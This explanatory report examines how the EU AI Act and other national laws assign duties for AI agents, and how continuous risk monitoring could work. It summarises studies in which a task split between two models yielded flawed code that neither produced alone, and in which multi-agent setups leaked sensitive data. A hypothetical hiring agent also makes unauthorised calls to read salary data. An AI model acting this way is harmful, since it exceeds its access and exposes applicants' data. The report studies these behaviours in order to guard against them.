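The EU has postponed the high-risk duties. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, gave final approval in June 2026 to amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Duties for the uses in Annex III moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028.

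One reason was the lack of harmonised standards, technical specifications that companies can follow to be presumed compliant. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. The main dates are now:

| Date | Rules that start to apply |
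|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on eight AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including Article 50 on transparency |
| 2 December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that generates sexual images without consent or child abuse material; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III |
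| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |

So in December 2026 the hiring agent is in the high-risk class, but its provider does not yet have to meet the duties for that class. Some providers may avoid these duties for longer, because the draft guidelines describe an exemption for high-risk systems that were on the market before a cut-off date. The exemption lasts until a system's design changes significantly. The draft puts the cut-off at 2 August 2026, but it predates the Council's final approval of the amendments. Developers of agents often replace models and add tools, so the exemption may not last long.

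The Act's bans already apply to every agent, whatever its risk class. The European Commission considers two particularly relevant: the ban on harmful manipulation and the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities. A sales agent that pressured a confused elderly customer into ruinous purchases could violate the second.

### When an agent must disclose that it is an AI

Article 50 also applies regardless of risk class. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. According to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's summary, *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026), the exception covers only cases where an average person would have "almost no doubt left". One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough.

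The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) advise that an agent should disclose both that it is an AI and on whose behalf it acts. If a human sales representative answered the purchasing agent's request for a price, the agent would have to identify itself as an AI acting for the retailer. The duty does not apply to background exchanges between AI systems if the outputs are not meant to reach a person, so the negotiation with the supplier's sales agent is probably exempt.

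The software firm cannot know in advance who will receive the agent's messages. In that case, the Commission wants the provider to build the agent so that it discloses that it is an AI whenever contact with a person is reasonably likely. The simplest way is for the purchasing agent to do so in every message. The agent should also tell the person who instructs it that it is an AI at key steps, such as authorisation. It should therefore have reminded the manager of this when it asked for approval of the €11,600. It is less clear whether the agent also had to reveal that another company's AI had proposed the 2,000 umbrellas.

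The guidelines' advice on naming the person behind the agent goes further than Article 50(1), which requires only that people learn they are dealing with an AI, so a company that ignored that advice would have an arguable defence. When the European Commission approved the text in July, its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) noted that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. By 5 November, the Commission's official page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), described them as adopted and listed most of the translations. The duty in the Act itself has applied since 2 August.

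### Harm from agents that are not high-risk

None of these rules would have prevented the umbrella shortage, in which 50 retailers' agents reserved the same stock on the same morning. Annex III does not list buying stock as a high-risk use. The rule on linked agents applies only when they share a high-risk purpose, and these agents worked for competing retailers and merely reacted to the same forecast and prices. Article 50 does not cover most of the messages, because they passed between machines.

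The Act's rules for models help a little. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as having systemic risk, meaning a large-scale risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities, and the model's autonomy and access to tools can determine whether it does so. The laboratory must then consider how agents might use its model. But the laboratory can't observe the umbrella market, and the 50 agents may run on models from several laboratories.

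If hospitals' agents reserved a scarce medicine the way these agents reserved umbrellas, patients at the slowest hospital could go without treatment. Annex III covers decisions about who is eligible for public healthcare, but not hospital purchasing. Even if every provider classified its agent correctly, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to any of them.

### Would an autonomy threshold help?

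Yousefi and colleagues (2025) propose a "risk jump", in which an agent would move into a stricter class once its autonomy passed a threshold. The appeal is that the class would depend less on what the provider writes in its sales material. If an agent makes 1,000 purchases overnight, nobody has time to notice a mistake, whether it buys umbrellas or medicines. Autonomy already matters elsewhere in the Act, including when models are designated as having systemic risk.

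Autonomy alone, however, is a poor measure of danger. An agent that spends a month reading suppliers' catalogues and writing reports without supervision is more autonomous than the purchasing agent, which waits for approval before it pays. But the unsupervised agent can do much less harm because it has no access to a bank. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes outside itself and the people whose rights those actions affect. They are describing existing law, but the same three factors are a good guide to where harm comes from.

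A threshold would also be easy to evade. A deployer can often change how many approvals an agent needs, so the same product could move above or below the threshold from one day to the next. Providers might add a confirmation button just to stay below it. The manager in the purchasing example had such a button and still bought 400 too many umbrellas. The Commission has rejected this approach for the uses in Annex III, where a provider cannot leave the high-risk class simply by requiring human involvement.

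Autonomy does matter when an agent also has tools. Access to a bank account is more dangerous when nobody reviews the payments, so a sensible trigger for high-risk status would combine autonomy and tool access, for example by covering agents that can spend money or reserve scarce goods without approval. Nannini and colleagues say the first task of compliance is a full inventory of an agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, so providers who follow their advice should already have the information needed to apply this trigger.

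### New uses in Annex III

The Commission could add such a trigger to Annex III without a new law. It reviews the list every year, and Article 7 lets it add uses. When it does so, the factors it must consider include the system's autonomy and whether a person can override it. Adding the trigger there would suit the Act better than a general threshold, since the list is already organised by use.

Under Article 7, however, a new use must belong to one of the eight existing areas, and its risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must be at least as great as that of the uses already listed. Agents that buy medicines for hospitals might qualify as part of essential services, but agents that buy umbrellas would not. Adding a category for commercial purchasing in general would require the Parliament and the Council to amend the Act.

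Both proposals would still classify agents one at a time. If all 50 purchasing agents were classified as high-risk, their providers' records might help an investigator reconstruct the shortage afterwards. But each agent could still pass its own assessment, because reserving stock and cancelling later is harmless when only one buyer does it. Preventing the shortage would require a duty that covers how agents interact, such as testing an agent in a simulated market with many similar agents. Someone would also have to monitor the real market. If the retailers all traded on one marketplace, its operator could see every reservation as it came in, but the Act imposes no duties on the operator unless it also supplies or uses an AI system.

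## Which duties fall on model providers, agent builders, deployers and tool suppliers?

Under the EU AI Act, the system provider, which builds the agent, has far more duties than any other party. Model providers have to document their models and inform the companies that build on them. Deployers mostly have to follow instructions and monitor the system, and tool suppliers owe little beyond what they promise in a contract. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk systems, so the hiring agent, which ranks applicants for the retailer's warehouse jobs, illustrates them better than the purchasing agent.

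| Party | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider (laboratory) | Document the model and inform companies that build on it (Article 53); assess and reduce systemic risk if the model is advanced enough (Article 55) | August 2025, or August 2027 for older models |
| System provider (software firm) | Meet the full set of high-risk requirements (Article 16) | December 2027 |
| Deployer (retailer) | Follow instructions, assign competent staff, monitor (Article 26) | December 2027 |
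| Tool supplier | Make a written agreement with the system provider (Article 25(4)) | December 2027 |

So in December 2026 only the laboratory's duties apply. The final text of the Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in the Official Journal of the European Union, rewrote Article 4, which covers all providers and deployers whatever the risk class. They must support the AI literacy of staff who work with the system, but need not guarantee any particular level. For the purchasing agent, the Act requires little of the software firm and the retailer beyond this duty, the bans and the transparency rules.

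### The model provider

Article 53 requires the laboratory to keep two sets of documents. The first describes for regulators how the laboratory trained and tested the model. The second must give companies that build on the model a good understanding of what it can and cannot do. An annex lists what the second set must contain, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it suits and the ways it can interact with outside software. The item on outside software is the closest the list comes to covering agents, but the list does not require results on how the model behaves once a customer connects it to a bank or has it bargain with another agent.

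Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out these duties in more detail. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral and Cohere have signed it, according to a developer guide from the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF).

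Gardhouse and colleagues explain that signatories with systemic-risk models must always examine four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other dangers. The Code requires them to evaluate the model both on single questions and inside a larger system with tools, where it can take a sequence of actions. It also lists collusion and failed coordination with other AI systems among the sources of risk.

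The Code therefore deals with interaction between agents more directly than the Act's own rules for high-risk systems. But it concerns harm on the scale of the EU market or society, and a model that sometimes accepts 400 too many umbrellas does not cause harm on that scale. Gardhouse and colleagues also point out that the Code mentions safeguards designed for agents without making them mandatory. Each provider judges which ones are suitable and necessary.

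### The system provider and the deployer

Before it sells the hiring agent, the software firm must set up risk management, write technical documentation, build in logging and human oversight, and reach suitable levels of accuracy and security. It must also register the agent in an EU database. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified documentation form, which the Omnibus requires the Commission to create. For recruitment, the firm carries out the conformity assessment itself, and no regulator approves the agent in advance.

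The firm also writes the instructions for use, which determine much of what the retailer must do. Under Article 26, the retailer must follow them, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor how the agent performs. If the retailer has reason to think the agent presents a risk, it must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend use. It must keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them.

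This arrangement works badly when the instructions omit something important. Nugteren describes a specification gap in the Act, which gives deployers no framework for stating, before they buy, how an agent should behave around other automated systems. A retailer might want its hiring agent to log every exchange with a recruitment agency's agent and never to accept a ranking from it, but the retailer has no standard way to request this or to check later that the agent does it. If the instructions don't mention other agents, the retailer can follow them fully and still be unprepared to deal with those agents.

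### Tool suppliers

The Act regulates the companies that supply an agent's tools mainly through Article 25(4). The current text, as reproduced in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, covers any third party that supplies "an AI system, AI model, tools, services, components, or processes" for a high-risk system. The supplier and the system provider must specify in a written agreement what information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act.

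*EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties in AI Act changes* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that officials in the European Parliament had provisionally agreed to extend cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models and to penalise breaches. The final amendment does both by adding the words "AI model" to Article 25(4) and allowing fines for breaches of Articles 25(2) and 25(4).

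The software firm could need many agreements. Nannini and colleagues list an applicant-tracking system, a calendar, email and an internal staff database among the systems a hiring agent typically uses. If the firm builds its agent around other companies' products, it needs terms with each supplier. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not, even if they are open-source. Formally, a laboratory that publishes its model for anyone to download must still make an agreement with a firm that builds a hiring agent on it, even if the laboratory has never heard of that firm.

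Services that an agent calls while running are an even harder case. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, gives the example of online search. The agent and the search engine are connected only during the call. The system provider would struggle to get a signed agreement, and the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service. The open-source exemption usually doesn't apply, because free services are rarely open source. Schnurr leaves open whether such services should be exempt.

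Schnurr also warns that suppliers may keep their products out of high-risk fields such as medicine if the duties are too heavy or too vague. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the CERRE members that supported or contributed to the series, and such companies would benefit from a narrow reading. The practical point about search engines still holds, because no search company will negotiate with every small maker of agents. Standard terms are more likely. The AI Office, the Commission body that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, may publish voluntary model terms for contracts, but Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that contracts alone will produce the cooperation agents require. They call the position of tool makers perhaps the hardest part of the many-hands problem, because these companies are neither model providers nor system providers.

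None of this helps with the purchasing agent, because Article 25(4) applies only to high-risk systems.

### When a deployer becomes the provider

The retailer can take on all the duties of a provider under Article 25(1) in any of these ways:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
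- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) discusses a case similar to that of the hiring agent. A retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs. Its personnel department later also uses the system for internal promotions, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Unless the original assessment anticipated these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

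Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might only extend the ranking to all its vacancies, or retrain the system on the past year's applications. It might also use the vendor's settings to change the scoring weights and lower the cut-off for the shortlist, which changes who gets interviews even though the code and training data stay the same.

Responsibility for later changes therefore depends largely on what the first assessment foresaw, and the software firm writes that assessment. CERRE calls the decision about how broad to make it a strategic choice. A broad assessment keeps the firm responsible for many later changes, while a narrow one turns customers into providers sooner. A firm that wants to save money has a reason to keep the assessment narrow, unless customers read the documents closely enough to object.

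Once the retailer becomes the provider, the software firm stops being the provider of that specific system. It must still cooperate closely with the retailer. The original Act already said so, but the amended Article 25(2) is more specific about what the first provider owes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about known limitations and failure modes
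- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

However, the first provider has none of these duties if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If the software firm excludes recruitment clearly enough to keep its office agent out of the high-risk class, the same wording may free it from helping the retailer if the retailer uses the agent for recruitment anyway. The retailer would then have a provider's duties without the documents it needs to carry them out.

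That seems fair if the retailer's management ignored a plain prohibition, but harsher if a few employees did so on their own initiative. CERRE describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. People in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs, and some use it to compare candidates systematically. It is unclear whether this changes the assistant's intended purpose. If the threshold for such a change is low, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems without noticing.

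CERRE adds that the software firm might still owe some help under Article 25(4), which has no matching exception. It also says the Act does not seem to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider. A firm with thousands of customers would have trouble discovering such changes itself. The Omnibus requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 25 and 26, which could settle some of these questions before the duties start.

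### Added tools and improvised subagents

Suppose the retailer connects the hiring agent to a tool that searches applicants' social media. A shared protocol can make this easy, but the software firm has never tested the combination. CERRE lists adding external tools among the changes that may alter a system's risks and affect its compliance. If the firm did not foresee such a tool in its assessment, the retailer has probably become the provider of the modified agent.

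But suppose the firm advertised that customers could connect any tool they liked. It can hardly call the change unforeseen, though it has assessed none of the tools they might choose. A firm can expect customers to add tools and still know nothing about the risks of a particular one. A sensible reading would therefore count a tool as foreseen only if the firm had actually assessed it, or the narrow type it belongs to. The firm could then list the assessed tools and types in its instructions and have the software block the rest.

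Subagents raise a different difficulty because an orchestrator can create ones that no person designed. Suppose the hiring agent is an orchestrator that starts one subagent to check references and another, of its own design, to estimate which applicants would quit within a year. If both run inside the software firm's system, the firm is still the provider of the whole system. The Commission's draft guidelines already treat linked agents with a joint high-risk purpose as one system, and it should make no difference that software wrote a subagent's instructions. The firm cannot list every subagent in advance, so it has to assess and limit the range of subagents that the orchestrator can create. Schnurr notes that subagents, each perhaps with its own model, can together behave differently from the individual models, which is a reason to analyse the complete system.

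The orchestrator might instead find another company's reference-checking agent online and send it the job. That company would be supplying an AI system for use in a high-risk one, so Article 25(4) would require a written agreement, but there would have been no time to make one. The software firm could comply by allowing the orchestrator to use only agents whose providers have already agreed terms. This would remove much of the appeal of open networks of agents, but it is probably worth it for decisions about people's jobs.

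The Act gives the least guidance when a general agent takes on a high-risk task on its own initiative. The manager tells the office agent to get the warehouse ready for Christmas, and the agent, finding too few staff on the rota, collects applications and ranks them. CERRE considers Article 25(1)(c) poorly suited to such cases because the purpose comes from the agent's behaviour, not from anyone's decision to deploy it that way. Under the draft guidelines, the software firm would be responsible if it had failed to exclude recruitment clearly. If the firm did exclude recruitment, the manager's instruction arguably changed the purpose, but the manager never mentioned hiring. CERRE also asks whether a restriction should have to be backed by technical safeguards. Requiring them would resolve most of this case, since a firm that wanted to avoid responsibility by excluding recruitment would have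 to build an agent that declines to rank applicants.

The laboratory could not have predicted the social media tool, the improvised subagent or the Christmas rota. Gardhouse and colleagues still want the laboratory to fix certain problems in the model. For example, if a model tends to reproduce sensitive training data, one correction by the laboratory is more reliable than separate filters from every company that builds an agent on that model.

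### Do deployers have too few duties?

An earlier CERRE paper (2025) on whether the AI Act is technology-neutral argued that agents shift much of the relevant risk to deployment choices. The retailer decides which accounts an agent can reach, how much it can spend and who approves its actions. On this view, Article 26 imposes light duties on the party with the most control, since they consist largely of following somebody else's instructions.

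"Control" is too broad a term here. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, a law journal article on the division of duties, builds on the four principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability. In the umbrella order, control and benefit favour giving the retailer more duties, because it set the budget and stood to gain from a low price. But foreseeability and capability favour giving more duties to the software firm, because the retailer could not see how the supplier had set up its sales agent and probably employs nobody who could test how two agents bargain.

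Adding to deployers' duties under Article 26 could also push risk management onto deployers who have little practical control. Gardhouse and colleagues note that software companies in the United States did this to their users. It would be better to tie a deployer's duties to the settings it actually chooses, for example by requiring it to record which tools and permissions it gave an agent and why. A bank with its own engineers could reasonably do more than a shop, but Article 26 imposes much the same duties on both.

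For many business agents, the weight of Article 26 is beside the point. It does not apply to the purchasing agent at all.

### Singapore and other countries

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published the voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Its recommendations start with the organisation that deploys the agent. That organisation should assess and limit the risks beforehand, keep people meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users use the agent responsibly. It should divide responsibility internally among managers, product teams, security staff and users, and also share it with outside companies such as model developers and tool providers, largely through contracts.

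In practice, the framework differs from the EU's approach in having no Annex III. A retailer in Singapore would get the same basic advice for its purchasing agent as for its hiring agent, which is to give it only the access it needs and to decide which actions require a person's approval. Following that advice would naturally lead to a quantity limit on the umbrella order. According to Nugteren, the framework also recognises that one agent's mistake can quickly cascade to others. But nobody can fine a company for ignoring the framework. It may matter most after a loss, if a court uses it to help decide what a careful company would have done.

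Binding law rarely mentions agents by name. The Omnibus added the words "Agentic AI" to the AI Act, but only in a new Annex XIV, which contains codes for the types of system that outside assessment bodies are competent to examine. The annex lists agents under "emerging AI technologies", and the code creates no duties for the companies that build or use agents.

The main AI laws in South Korea and Japan have no separate category for agents either. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, defines AI systems by their varying autonomy and adaptability, much as the EU's does. It divides businesses into those that develop AI and those that offer products or services using it, and it adds duties for "high-impact" uses, including recruitment. The hiring agent would face extra duties there too, but the purchasing agent probably would not. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 asks businesses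 to cooperate with government policy and contains no fines.

China's binding 2023 measures on generative AI put responsibility on whoever provides a service to the public, including through a programming interface. They don't mention agents, and they exclude companies that use the technology without offering it to the public. They would seem to cover a shopping agent for consumers but not a retailer's internal purchasing agent.

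### Proposed new duties

Nugteren, who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, proposes that providers document how their systems behave around other agents. The documents would cover behaviour under competitive and cooperative pressure, the protocols an agent uses and the limits on what it can do. Providers would also have to state where they had done no multi-agent testing. Model providers would report what they know about how their models interact with other agents, while system providers and deployers, who can see the setting in which the agents are used, would have the main responsibility for testing.

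The statement about missing tests is the easiest of these ideas to carry out and possibly the most useful. If the software firm had written that it never tested the purchasing agent against sales agents that offer volume discounts, the manager might have set a maximum quantity. But every provider might print the same sentence saying that it has not tested its product with other agents. To be useful, the statement would have to name the kinds of agent the provider did test against and describe what happened. Under the present Act, such a duty would fit into the documents for general-purpose models and high-risk systems. The purchasing agent would be covered only through its model, so the duty would fall on the laboratory that made the model, which knows nothing about umbrella suppliers.

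Procurement templates could apply more widely, because they don't depend on an agent's risk class. Nugteren suggests that the AI Office and the EU's cybersecurity agency write specifications that deployers can use when they buy an agent, covering identification, logging and safeguards for coordination. A small retailer has little bargaining power, but it can send suppliers a standard list of questions. The template doesn't cover the other party's agent in a transaction, because the retailer has no contract with the company that built it.

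A template could also include a promise not to reserve more stock than the user intends to buy. If all 50 retailers in the umbrella shortage had bought agents on those terms, much of the panic might not have happened. But a retailer that adopted the term alone would have lost its umbrellas to the other 49. A marketplace or a regulator therefore has to impose such terms on everyone.

Another proposal is a duty of loyalty, which would require acting in the user's interest, as lawyers must for their clients and doctors for their patients. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed something similar for online companies that hold people's data. Such a duty would suit personal agents well. For example, a shopping agent that steers its user towards whichever shop pays its maker the highest commission may do everything the user asked and still cost the user money. Consumer law already prohibits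 misleading people about such payments, but a duty of loyalty could prohibit the steering itself. In 2019, Lina Khan and David Pozen objected to Balkin's proposal, arguing that a company cannot be loyal to its users if its profits depend on exploiting them. This objection is stronger for agents funded by advertising or commissions than for those that users pay for directly.

A duty of loyalty to the user also does not protect the people an agent deals with on the user's behalf. A job applicant gains nothing from a hiring agent's loyalty to the retailer. In the umbrella shortage, all 50 purchasing agents served their users faithfully. A strict duty to put the user first might even stop a software firm from limiting how much its agent can reserve. Any law imposing such a duty would have to let providers build agents that refuse some profitable instructions because they would harm others.

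## What would continuous risk assessment involve?

Continuous risk assessment means that a company tests an agent before release, sets limits on how it may behave, checks whether it stays within them, and restricts or retests it when it doesn't. The EU AI Act will require most of these steps for high-risk systems from December 2027. They are hardest to apply to agents that deal with other companies' agents, because nobody can test every combination in advance and, after release, each company sees only its own side of each interaction.

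### Why one test before release is not enough

Someone can misuse two AI models together to do harmful tasks that either model alone would rarely or never complete. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, wrote 100 programming tasks with three possible security flaws each, and tried to get working code that contained a chosen flaw. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused and never succeeded. The weaker Llama 2 70B usually complied but wrote poor code, and succeeded about 3% of the time at best. The researchers then asked Claude for a clean program, without mentioning the flaw, and asked Llama to add the flaw. This combination succeeded 43% of the time.

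Nugteren overstates this result by citing it as a failure that "emerged solely from interaction", since a person split the job and gave each model its part. The gain from combining models also varied a lot. Another weak model, Mixtral 8x7B, scored 25% alone and only 31% with Claude. The code was judged by GPT-4 rather than by security experts. The experiment is good evidence that testing models for misuse one at a time misses something, but weaker evidence about accidents between a purchasing agent and a sales agent.

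Tests on newer models more closely match how companies build agents. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) gave harmless-sounding instructions to agents that operate a computer. Safety-trained models caused harm more often inside a multi-agent framework, where an orchestrator directs a second agent, than alone. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet in both roles, one framework caused harm in roughly 88% to 93% of cases. The researchers designed the cases to expose weaknesses, so these are not everyday failure rates.

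*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) also found more violations when several agents worked together, mostly in what they accessed and what they told each other. The agents usually wrote to a permitted recipient but included sensitive information. Similarly, a hiring agent might attach an applicant's medical note to a message it is allowed to send to a reference checker. The comparison with single agents is inexact because an agent working alone cannot break a rule about sharing information with other agents.

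Even one agent combines a model and a harness. *AgentS4D* (2026) tested 20 such pairings and found that the same model could be more or less safe depending on its harness. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) compared science agents with the OpenAI models inside them. Some agents complied with harmful requests more often than the bare model did, including some whose science scores rose and some whose scores fell. If the software firm puts a new model into its hiring agent and checks only that the rankings are as good as before, it could miss that the agent had become less safe.

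Researchers in these studies assembled the combinations themselves, which nobody can do for a whole market. The 50 purchasing agents in the umbrella shortage form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three. At an hour per test, one person would need about seven months to test the pairs and more than nine years to test the groups of three. Software can run many tests at once, but each time a firm updates its agent, 49 pairs and 1,176 groups of three need retesting. Testing pairs and groups of three might still miss the shortage, because it arose when dozens of agents reserved stock on the same morning.

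### What the law requires after release

Article 9 of the EU AI Act makes risk management a "continuous iterative process" throughout the life of a high-risk system, according to the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page. The provider must identify and estimate foreseeable risks, update that assessment with what it learns from use, and reduce the risks until what remains is acceptable. It must also test the system before release against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". The Act therefore accepts that an agent will sometimes fail, but requires the provider to set an acceptable failure rate in advance.

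Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The software firm cannot redesign another company's reference checker, but it can limit what its own agent sends to the checker and how much the agent relies on the reply. Most interaction risks therefore still fall within the article.

Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means collecting and studying data on how a system behaves in use. The provider must analyse interaction with other AI systems "where relevant" (European Commission, *Article 72*). The Act's preamble extends this to other devices and software, so the hiring agent's calendar and staff database count too (European Commission, *Recital 155*). A firm that advertises its agent's ability to deal with other agents would struggle to argue that those interactions are irrelevant. The European Commission must publish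 guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start.

Nugteren objects that each provider analyses only the interactions its own system encounters, and that providers have no mechanism for sharing their findings. The software firm can read the reference checker's replies without learning why they changed. If ten firms each notice a few odd replies from the same checker, each may have too little evidence to act.

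Article 43(4), as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if the same customer keeps using the system. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as an unforeseen change that affects compliance or the intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts systems that continue to learn if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The preamble gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may require reassessment, according to the European Commission's *Recital 128* page.

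A risk can grow without any system meeting that definition. CERRE describes a hospital with four AI systems from different vendors. The first scores each patient's surgical risk, and an alarm system on the ward uses the score to decide how sensitive its alarms should be. The first vendor recalibrates its scores on newer patient data, following a plan it declared in advance. The alarm system hasn't changed, but it now receives scores unlike those its vendor tested it with, so it may miss patients who are getting worse. Each vendor should study such interactions under Article 72, but probably none needs a new conformity assessment.

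### The Code of Practice's cycle

The Code of Practice has a more explicit cycle for laboratories whose models carry systemic risk. Its text appears in *Safety & Security Chapter*, a page from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as a date or a stage of development, and monitor the model after release. They carry out a full assessment before release, and another whenever they have reasonable grounds to think their case for the model's safety no longer holds. The listed grounds include access to additional tools and new kinds of integration. If the laboratory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the assessment before releasing the change.

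A laboratory also sends the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions, such as for models whose capabilities and behaviour have not changed. If the risk is unacceptable, the laboratory must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary.

The Code's most useful idea for agents may be its requirement that a laboratory write down, before release, the foreseeable conditions under which its safety case would fail. The software firm could do the same for the hiring agent, stating, for example, that its assessment no longer holds if the agent gains access to social media or starts dealing with agents that represent applicants. But the Code does not bind the firm. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, and the cycle concerns risks to society at large.

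### A procedure for the hiring agent

Combining these rules with proposals from researchers gives a procedure that a software firm could follow now.

1. **List what the agent can reach.** The list covers every tool, permission, account, memory store and connected agent, and the people whom the agent's actions affect. An entry might read: staff database, read only, names and job titles.
2. **Test interaction scenarios.** Nugteren suggests testing kinds of situation instead of every possible partner: competitive pressure, conflicting instructions, and systems with different aims. The firm could simulate a recruitment agency's agent that exaggerates its candidates' experience. It should run each scenario many times with varied wording because, as Reid and colleagues point out, an agent that succeeds once may not succeed consistently.
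3. **Set limits outside the model.** Adam Leon Smith, a co-author of the paper by Nannini and colleagues, notes in a short summary of it that an instruction not to delete files is not a security control. It is safer to give the agent no delete function. Smith also reports a rule of thumb from Spain's data-protection authority: without human oversight, an agent should not combine untrusted input, sensitive data and autonomous action that affects people. The hiring agent does all three if it reads CVs and sends rejections, so a person should approve the rejections.
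4. **Log and sample.** Software counts every tool call, and people read a sample of complete runs. The firm also saves regular copies of the agent's tool list, memory and permissions, so that it can compare March with January.
5. **Define what triggers reassessment.** Some triggers are events, such as a new model or tool, and others are measurements, such as the number of unauthorised calls. A fixed date helps to catch slow changes, and EU firms that use automated trading already assess themselves every year.
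6. **Restrict or withdraw.** The firm decides in advance who may remove a tool, restore an earlier version or switch the agent off, and on what evidence.

The purchasing agent is not high-risk, so the Act requires none of this for it. The second step would still have been worthwhile, because a single scenario with a volume discount might have shown that the agent would buy 2,000 umbrellas when the shops needed 1,600.

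### Twenty unauthorised calls

Suppose the hiring agent completes 10,000 runs a month across all the firm's customers. In testing, it made about one unauthorised tool call per 1,000 runs, typically an attempt to read salaries in a staff database. The firm accepted this rate because the database refuses such requests. The firm therefore expects about ten unauthorised calls a month, but in March it counts 20.

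If calls occur independently at a constant average rate of λ per month, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of exactly k calls in a month as e^(−λ) λ^k / k!. With λ = 10, the probability of 20 or more calls is about 0.35%, or one month in 290, so chance is a poor explanation for a month with that many. The calculation assumes that nothing changed, so it doesn't show that the agent has changed with 99.65% certainty.

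The result also depends on how the firm estimated the expected ten calls. If it used a single earlier month with ten calls, the true average could easily have been 12 or 13. If the rate did not change and there were 30 calls over the two months, at least 20 would fall in the second month about 5% of the time. That is much weaker evidence of a change than a probability of 0.35%, so a firm needs a long test period before release to get a reliable baseline.

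The calls may not be independent either. A single run might repeat the same forbidden request 11 times. *AgentS4D* had a similar problem because its 328 test cases came from only 76 tasks, so it calculated its margins of error by task. The software firm could likewise count runs with at least one unauthorised call.

Choosing the limit involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed changes:

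| Alarm at | Chance of a false alarm in a month | Chance of catching a doubled rate in a month |
|---|---|---|
| 16 calls | 4.9% | 84% |
| 20 calls | 0.35% | 53% |

If the rate doubles, a firm that waits for 20 calls will miss the change in almost half of all months. It could instead have engineers read the logs at 16 calls and cut off access to the database at 20. But a false alarm becomes more likely as a firm tracks more measures. With 100 independent measures, each with the same false alarm rate as the limit of 20, the chance of at least one false alarm in a month is about 29%.

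The Act does not specify what must happen at the twentieth call, but Article 9 requires the firm to include the finding in its risk evaluation. Its engineers should first check what the agent was trying to read and whether it succeeded, since 20 refused requests for salaries matter less than one successful request for medical records. They should block the route in the meantime, which causes little disruption if the agent never had permission to use it. If the firm has reason to think the agent no longer meets the Act's requirements, Article 20 obliges it to correct, disable, withdraw or recall the agent immediately. Serious harm would also trigger the separate rules on incident reports.

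### Is it drift or a substantial modification?

The count alone cannot answer this. Behavioural drift is a gradual change in how an agent acts after release, through memory, new tools, updates or contact with other agents. It describes behaviour, while a substantial modification is a legal category that depends on what caused the change and what the provider foresaw. The same 20 calls could have any of these causes:

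| Cause | Likely answer |
|---|---|
| Customers advertised more senior jobs, which always produced more such calls | Neither, but the firm's estimate of the risk was too low |
| The agent saved notes that salary data improves its rankings | Drift, and a substantial modification if the firm had not foreseen it and it affects compliance |
| The firm installed the laboratory's new model | A substantial modification if unplanned and if it affects compliance |
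| A customer connected a new tool | Possibly a substantial modification, which could make the customer the provider |
| A recruitment agency's agent began asking for salaries | Drift through contact with another agent, but probably no modification of the hiring agent |

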